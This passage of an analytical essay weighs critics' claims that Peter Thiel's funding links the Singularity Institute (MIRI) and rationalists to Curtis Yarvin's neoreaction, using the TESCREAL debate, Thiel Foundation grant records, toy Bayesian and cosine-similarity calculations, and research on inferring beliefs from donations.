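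This is good evidence that the AI-risk world is small and close-knit, but it doesn't show that Yarvin was in the music hall. Duncan describes him as a blogger who "found the ear of several billionaire patrons" and whose ideas reached the vice-president's office, so on this account they spread through investors and politicians.

The rationalists knew Yarvin early, but they met him through blogs, before Tlon existed. He commented on Overcoming Bias, and the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote that blog with Yudkowsky, debated him in person.

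Other people found Yarvin's ideas without a patron's help. In March 2014 Justine Tunney, a Google engineer who had been prominent in the Occupy Wall Street protests, petitioned the White House to retire all government employees, hand administrative authority to the technology industry and make Google's Eric Schmidt "CEO of America". Pein traced the first demand to a talk Yarvin gave in 2012. To explain her position, Tunney told her Twitter followers to read Mencius Moldbug.

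### Michael Anissimov

At least one person who worked for the Singularity Institute later became a neoreactionary writer. Michael Anissimov handled the institute's media relations, and in 2013 he helped start a blog called More Right, a play on LessWrong. Spitfire List's *The Will to Create Man Anew* describes him as a former media officer at the "Thiel-funded" institute who published a white nationalist manifesto. Spitfire List is a partisan source, but Anissimov's old job and his neoreactionary writing are not in dispute.

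The label "Thiel-funded" adds nothing to that description of Anissimov. He is connected to the institute by his job and to neoreaction by his writing, so his career would be just as awkward for the institute if Thiel had never given it money.

His case shows that someone could work for an AI-risk organisation and become a neoreactionary. It may also suggest that something in the culture, perhaps a fondness for unpopular arguments, made the move easier, but a single case can't show how common the move was. To implicate the institute, critics would have to show that he held these views while he was speaking for it, or that he won over his colleagues.

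Yudkowsky disowned More Right almost at once. In November 2013, responding to TechCrunch's article on neoreaction, he wrote that the blog was not an acknowledged offspring of LessWrong, which he said had always been explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment. He added that any neoreactionary who cited him as a supporter did so without his consent. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but the timing counts in his favour. He wrote it in the year Founders Fund invested in Tlon, while Thiel was still supporting his institute, so any wish Thiel had for the two camps to be friendly did not stop him.

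Scott Alexander rejected neoreaction at much greater length. He published a sympathetic summary of it in early 2013 and an "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" that October. The FAQ disputes, among other things, the claim that kings made their countries safer and more stable than democracies do.

His later essay on Astral Codex Ten, *Moldbug Sold Out*, is harder to classify. In it he calls Yarvin's early work "genuinely interesting" speculation about autocracy, though perhaps unrealistic, and mainly accuses Yarvin of deserting it. A critic could fairly say that Alexander gave Yarvin a more patient hearing than most people would. But Alexander also disagreed with him, and neither the hearing nor the disagreement required funding.

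### One older ideology

Gebru and Torres's argument depends little on Thiel. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they consider a single bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform the world, and cosmists want to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states the central claim of Gebru and Torres's paper, that the drive to build general AI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics.

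Globaia's guide traces a line from eugenics through transhumanism to the Singularity Institute. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human stock by selective breeding. The biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. The Extropy Institute, founded in 1988, was the first organised group of modern transhumanists, and Yudkowsky belonged to that scene before he started the Singularity Institute.

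Gebru and Torres also cite statements by people in these movements. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising their paper, adds that they found support in these movements for Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and IQ. Globaia also quotes Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scoring system that awarded points only for an IQ above 120 and would have deducted points from a candidate with an average IQ.

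Shared funding is secondary to this argument. According to the guide, the seven movements share "founders, funders and a family tree", but how closely they descend from eugenics doesn't depend on who funded them. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the pair explain that the acronym began as a convenience, because the same people, such as Nick Bostrom, kept turning up in several movements and listing every connection had become unmanageable.

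Neoreaction isn't one of the seven movements grouped under TESCREAL, so even if Gebru and Torres are right about everything, they have linked Yudkowsky to Galton and not to Yarvin. It's Her Factory's *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction* makes the missing link by definition, saying that "TESCREAL is neoreaction that leans analytic", while the Dark Enlightenment leans continental. The terms refer to the two main schools of academic philosophy, analytic being closer to logic and science and continental to literary studies. The author came up with this distinction to explain the subject to a spouse, and it probably helped. It fails as a classification because neoreactionaries want to abolish elections and none of the seven movements requires that.

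In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan usefully distinguishes what people believe from what they take for granted when they argue. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while Andreessen thinks delaying it will kill people. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant. The acronym can help an outsider notice such shared assumptions, but it misleads when critics treat anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. For example, an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

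Brennan, who was writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, is hardly neutral. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh are harder to dismiss on those grounds, because they criticise the acronym from the left. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which supports both human enhancement and social equality, so he is a counterexample to the idea that transhumanism leads naturally to reactionary politics. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that Gebru and Torres have lumped together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. They disputed the label again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

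Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more briefly, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." However, the only cosmist named in Globaia's guide is Ben Goertzel, who was once the Singularity Institute's director of research. The critics are right that the same few people keep turning up, but their inference that those people agree is weaker, since Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed openly about how dangerous AI was.

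Critics disagree about where these movements' ideas came from. Armistead (2016), in *The Silicon Ideology*, derives neoreaction from the "techno-utopian right-libertarianism pervasive in the tech industry" and names Thiel among the figures neoreactionaries were courting. This explains Thiel, whose libertarianism is well documented, better than it explains the institute's fear of superintelligence. Armistead also points out that eugenics was a liberal project whose supporters included John Maynard Keynes, Theodore Roosevelt and the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger. Anyone who condemns rationalism for its descent from eugenicists should therefore also condemn Keynesian economics and family planning.

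One reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies Gebru and Torres's method to their own views, tracing their complaints about false utopias to a narrow strand of early and mid-twentieth-century theology. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the complaints wrong, just as tracing rationalism to Galton wouldn't make rationalism wrong.

Two books compare the ideas directly, and neither comparison depends on who funded whom. Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017) examines Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land together, as three system-builders whose reasoning leads them to frightening conclusions. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) finds the same faith in salvation by technology behind billionaires' plans for superintelligence, space colonies and eternal life.

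The most troubling resemblance is the interest in race and inherited intelligence, which is part of neoreactionary doctrine and has repeatedly embarrassed Extropians and rationalists. The evidence for it is what people wrote under their own names, and it would be just as serious if Thiel had funded none of them.

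## How much a shared funder can prove

The critics' best evidence is what people wrote and where they worked, but the payments may also be relevant. Peter Thiel's money went to both the Singularity Institute and Curtis Yarvin's company, so a reader might reasonably think it a little more likely that the two organisations share some aims. How much more likely depends mostly on how many other projects he funded and why he funded them.

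### Agreement does not pass through a funder

A funder can support two recipients who disagree with each other. Suppose a funder expects superintelligence and rejects democracy. The funder shares the first belief with an institute that expects superintelligence but does not object to democracy, and the second with a neoreactionary who has no interest in AI, though these two recipients share neither belief with each other.

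Cosine similarity measures how closely two such positions point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and negative for opposed ones. It equals the sum of the products of the two parties' scores on each belief, divided by the product of their positions' distances from (0, 0). For the institute and the funder, this gives (1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (1 × √2) = 0.71. The neoreactionary also scores 0.71 with the funder. But the similarity between the institute and the neoreactionary is (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (1 × 1) = 0.

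The result is less extreme if both recipients are closer to the funder. If each has a similarity of *c* with him, their similarity with each other can be as low as 2*c*² − 1. This minimum is about 0 when *c* is 0.71 and 0.62 when *c* is 0.9. We can therefore infer that the recipients agree with each other only if both agree with the funder about nearly everything. Thiel has called godlike AI "nonsense" and said that Yarvin's strongman would not work, so his views were probably not that close to either recipient's.

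Two recipients of the same money can even be opponents. If the institute is placed at (1, −0.5), meaning that it mildly supports democracy, its similarity with the funder is still positive, at 0.32, but its similarity with the neoreactionary falls to −0.45. This placement may be more accurate, since Yudkowsky publicly disowned a neoreactionary blog.

A critic could fairly object that the example leaves out whatever the two recipients have in common, and some critics may have this in mind. Suppose both also think that a clever few should make the important decisions. Adding that belief as a third score puts the institute at (1, 0, 1) and the neoreactionary at (0, 1, 1), which raises their similarity from 0 to 0.5. But critics would have to establish the third score from what each side wrote and did. Thiel's payments to both would not help, because he could have paid them for the beliefs they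 don't share.

### What a second grant adds

A shared funder doesn't guarantee agreement but might still make it more probable, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate by how much. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Imagine a funder who could back any of 500 unconventional projects and backs 100 of them. He has already funded project A. Before checking who funds project B, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that A and B share aims. If they don't, B has the ordinary chance of a grant, which is 0.2. If they do, suppose its chance doubles to 0.4, because whatever he liked about A is probably present in B. The observer then learns that he funded B as well. The probability that A and B share aims becomes

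(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.22 = 18%.

That is higher than 10%, but A and B still probably don't share aims. If the funder is picky and backs only 5 of the 500, an unrelated project has a 0.01 chance of getting his money. If sharing A's aims raises that chance to 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.02 / 0.029, or a 69% chance that A and B share aims.

| Funder | B's chance if aims differ | B's chance if aims are shared | Probability of shared aims after the grant | Highest possible probability |
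|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, 100 of 500 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 18% | 36% |
| Picky, 5 of 500 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 69% | 92% |

Even if sharing A's aims made a grant to B certain, as in the last column, the broad funder's second grant could not raise the probability above 36%, because he so often funds projects unrelated to A. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the observer had begun at 1%, the picky funder's grant would have raised it to only 17%.

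Thiel's case is weaker evidence of shared aims than either example, because the second payment, Founders Fund's stake in Tlon, was an investment and not a grant. Agreement between Yarvin and Yudkowsky would not have made Tlon's shares worth more. SMU's biography of Thiel names SpaceX, LinkedIn, Yelp and Spotify among the companies he helped through the firm or his private investing, and nobody looks for a shared ideology among them. If shared aims made the investment a fifth more likely, the observer's estimate would rise from 10% to about 12%.

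Many investors would have refused to deal with Yarvin at all, so the Tlon investment is evidence about the investors who made it, and may suggest that they were selective. It is very weak evidence about an AI nonprofit that took no part in the decision.

### One pair out of thousands

The calculation also assumes that the observer chose A and B before looking at the funder's list. Critics of Thiel mostly started with a famous funder and then picked out two recipients that looked alarming together.

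A funder with 100 recipients has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of them. If one in every thousand pairs of unrelated recipients looked sinister side by side, the funder would have about five such pairs by chance, and a determined reader could write an article about each. Nobody writes articles linking the SENS Foundation, an anti-ageing group, to Newbigin House, a Christian institution, though the Thiel Foundation also funded both in 2014.

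Critics can reply that they already had reasons to suspect a connection. Yarvin commented on the blog where Yudkowsky wrote, and Michael Anissimov worked for the institute before he became a neoreactionary writer. These links are good reasons to start with a probability above 10%. However, they are separate evidence, and a critic who then cites the shared funder as independent confirmation has to allow for how little the funder adds.

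A fairer test, which no one seems to have tried, would use all the pairs of projects. Readers who didn't know who had funded each project could rate how far each pair agreed, and a researcher could then compare the ratings for Thiel's pairs with those for pairs that had different funders. If Thiel's recipients agreed with one another no more than the others did, the researcher could not infer their beliefs from his funding.

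### How broad a funder Thiel is

The Thiel Foundation's tax return for 2014 provides real figures to replace some of the invented numbers. That year the foundation paid about $8 million to 96 recipients, who form 4,560 possible pairs. The table groups the recipients by cause.

| Cause | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel Fellowships for young people | 61 | $2,025,438 | 25% |
| Science companies, through the Breakout Labs programme | 6 | $1,616,000 | 20% |
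| Work on the thinker René Girard, through the Imitatio programme | 15 | $728,983 | 9% |
| Anti-ageing research (SENS and Methuselah Foundations) | 2 | $700,000 | 9% |
| San Francisco Foundation | 1 | $697,400 | 9% |
| Newbigin House of Studies | 1 | $500,000 | 6% |
| Leverage Research | 1 | $400,000 | 5% |
| Helen Whitney Productions, a film company | 1 | $350,000 | 4% |
| AI risk (MIRI) | 1 | $250,000 | 3% |
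| Think tanks (Ayn Rand, Hudson and Acton Institutes) | 3 | $250,000 | 3% |
| Seasteading Institute | 1 | $216,983 | 3% |
| Human Rights Foundation | 1 | $200,000 | 3% |
| Other, including American Friends of Bilderberg | 2 | $30,000 | under 1% |

The seasteading grant is surprising because Thiel had left the Seasteading Institute's board in 2011. Neither Yarvin nor Tlon is on the list. Nothing on it relates to press freedom either, although SMU's biography of Thiel, from about two years earlier, says he sponsored the Committee to Protect Journalists.

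Counting all 96 recipients probably exaggerates how broad Thiel's own tastes are, because most were young people who won a fellowship, and he may have had little to do with choosing them. Without the three programmes, 14 general grants remain, which are more likely to reflect his own decisions. Fourteen recipients make only 91 pairs, so an alarming pair among them would be less likely to arise by chance.

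But the general grants are also a mixed group. They went to both Newbigin House, a Christian organisation, and the Ayn Rand Institute, whose namesake thought religious faith was an enemy of reason. If sharing a funder showed that two organisations agreed, it would show that these two did. The evidence would even be stronger than it is for MIRI and Tlon, because both received grants from the same funder in the same year.

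Later lists are just as varied. GrantExec, a database of grant-makers, lists $4.25 million from the foundation to Donors Trust, $3 million to the New Venture Fund and $250,000 to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. It dates the grants to 2023, but the total assets it gives for the foundation match those in the foundation's 2021 return. The LittleSis database's entry for the same $3 million is probably correct, although it looked like a mistake because the New Venture Fund supports progressive causes. Donors Trust passes money on to other groups, mostly conservative and libertarian ones, and the foundation's return doesn't show which groups received its money.

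According to Granted AI, another database, the foundation supported 107 organisations between 2020 and 2022. Adding the 96 recipients from 2014, and allowing for a few that appear twice, gives nearly 200 in four years of a history that goes back to about 2005. MIRI's $1,627,000 was equal to about 3% of the $52.7 million that the foundation spent on charitable purposes from 2009 to 2015, and its true share was lower because some of the gifts came before 2009.

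Thiel therefore looks more like the broad funder than the picky one, but we don't know how many projects he turned down. If he considered ten projects for every general grant he made, he funded 10% of them, and a second grant could raise a 10% suspicion of shared aims to at most 53%. If shared aims only doubled a project's chances of funding, theaised suspicion would again be 18%.

### When donations do reveal beliefs

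Political scientists infer beliefs from money with some success. Adam Bonica's *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace* (2014) estimated the ideology of American politicians and their donors from more than 100 million campaign contributions. When he released the data, they covered 51,572 candidates and 13.7 million individual donors, according to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2013).

Bonica assumes that people tend to give to candidates who share their views. One version of his method starts with politicians whose positions are known from their votes in Congress. It places each donor at the average position of the politicians she supported, weighted by the size of her gifts, and then places each candidate at the average position of his donors, weighted the same way. A newcomer who has never cast a vote therefore gets a score once he receives money from people who have also given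 to other politicians.

*Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions* (Bonica, 2016) trained a computer model to improve the predictions by learning which donors are informative. The model used 63,992 donors who had each given to at least 15 politicians with a voting record, plus a rough summary of everyone else's gifts. Its scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on actual votes. Much of that correlation comes from telling Democrats from Republicans, which is easy, but it was still about 0.8 within each party. Money that candidates had raised before they entered Congress predicted their later votes about as well as their first two years of voting did.

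Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, found that Bonica's original donor scores were barely better than party alone for predicting votes in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2012. They predicted 91.7% of votes correctly from party alone and 91.8% with the donor scores, which cut the errors by about 1%. One Republican, Dave Reichert, was among the most liberal in his party by his 2010 votes, but his donor score placed him in its conservative wing.

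The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Bonica covered 1979 to 2014, which includes a period when party was a poorer guide to how members voted. On his figures, the original scores predicted House votes with about 10% fewer errors than party alone, and the newer model with about 18% fewer. Donations contain information about beliefs, but in a polarised Congress most of it is about party.

The method also fails without many donors. If Thiel were the sole donor to MIRI and the sole donor to Tlon, both would get his score and appear to agree perfectly, as would any two projects funded solely by the same person. Other donors make the scores differ. Suppose Thiel scores 1 on a scale of hostility to democracy and all of MIRI's other donors score 0. MIRI would score 0.15 for the decade to 2015, when he supplied about 15% of its revenue, and under 0.03 on its revenue since 2010.

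Bonica can check his donor-based scores against votes, because members of Congress vote on the same bills. AI researchers and neoreactionaries have no such common record, so even with a long list of their donors, nobody could tell whether a score based on it was right. Campaign donors also choose between candidates for the same kind of job, whereas Thiel could choose an AI nonprofit without rejecting a neoreactionary's plan for monarchy.

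### Whether donors change what recipients do

All of this treats the recipients' beliefs as fixed, but a funder might also change them. In the two-axis example, suppose the funder at (1, 1) moves the institute to (1, 0.5) and the neoreactionary to (0.5, 1). The two recipients' similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. A funder who influences his recipients could thus create an affinity that did not exist when he chose them.

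Companies do seem to influence charities in this way. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to American federal agencies about proposed rules from 2003 to 2016. They matched these comments with records of which companies' charitable foundations had given money to which nonprofits.

According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Intersection of Corporate Philanthropy and Private Sector Lobbying* (2019), which summarised an earlier version of the study, a nonprofit was two to four times as likely to comment on a rule shortly after a company gave it money. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than did comments from nonprofits without such a link. When both the company and its recent grantees commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's view. Bertrand and colleagues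 conclude that companies use charitable grants to get favourable comments.

The timing matters because companies may give to charities that already agree with them. Bombardini, one of the researchers, writes in a policy brief that nonprofits' comments become more similar to the donor's after the donation, which long-standing agreement would not explain. A grant might also pay for staff who help a charity comment more often, but that would not explain the increased similarity.

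Individual cases are less conclusive than a comparison across many grants. ProMarket describes a shelter that backed AT&T's merger with T-Mobile immediately after getting a grant from AT&T's foundation. Save the Children dropped its campaign for a tax on sugary drinks around the time PepsiCo gave it $5 million in 2009. Either charity might have done the same without the money.

By contrast, the political scientist Jordan Kujala said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Donor Opinion Distorts American Parties* that researchers had looked for decades for an effect of money on votes in Congress, with little success. The difference may be partly because a member of Congress has thousands of donors and must also please voters, while a charity may depend on a few large gifts.

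By that reasoning, Thiel had some chance of influencing the Singularity Institute in its early years, when he was one of its largest donors. But a company that comments on a rule wants a specific result soon, such as approval for a merger, while Thiel was paying for work he thought might take decades.

Even if Thiel had influenced the institute, that would not necessarily link it to Yarvin. If Thiel had persuaded the institute to favour faster AI development, it would have moved closer to him on that subject but no closer to Yarvin on democracy. To create the affinity the critics describe, he would have had to push both recipients towards the same view.

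### Evidence that would count for more

A condition attached to a grant would be much better evidence of influence than the grant itself. The published terms of Thiel's gifts specified how much other donors had to give, not what the institute should study. Any further conditions would be in a grant letter, which the foundation doesn't have to publish.

The foundation's 2014 return shows that its president, Jonathan Cain, sat on the SENS Foundation's board, and the same column lists "None" for MIRI. A board seat gives a donor's representative a vote on what the charity does. The "None" is only weak evidence that MIRI had no such tie, because the column is meant for recipients who are individuals.

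Private correspondence could reveal both motives and influence. Leaked messages already provide some of the best evidence about Thiel's friendship with Yarvin. Comparable evidence for the shared-funder argument would be a letter in which Thiel told the institute that he was backing Yarvin for the same reason, or one in which Yudkowsky and Yarvin discussed common plans. No such letter has come to light, but this is only slight evidence against an alliance, since most private letters never become public.

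Researchers could also look for changes in the institute's work, much as Bertrand and colleagues did with comments on regulations. The institute dated its papers and posts, and the timing of several of Thiel's payments is roughly known. Readers who didn't know those dates could rate how close each publication was to Thiel's stated views, and researchers could check whether the ratings rose after he paid. They would also need to compare the institute with similar organisations that Thiel did not fund. Otherwise they might credit him with MIRI's move towards technical research, which it had announced a year before his 2013 match.

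The best evidence that the recipients themselves agreed would be a joint project, such as a paper by authors from both sides or work by Tlon engineers on the Singularity Institute's problems. People seldom spend months working with someone whose aims they reject. If such a project were 50 times as likely between allies as between strangers, it would raise the observer's estimate from 10% to 85%, more than the picky funder's grant did. No such project between the two is on record.
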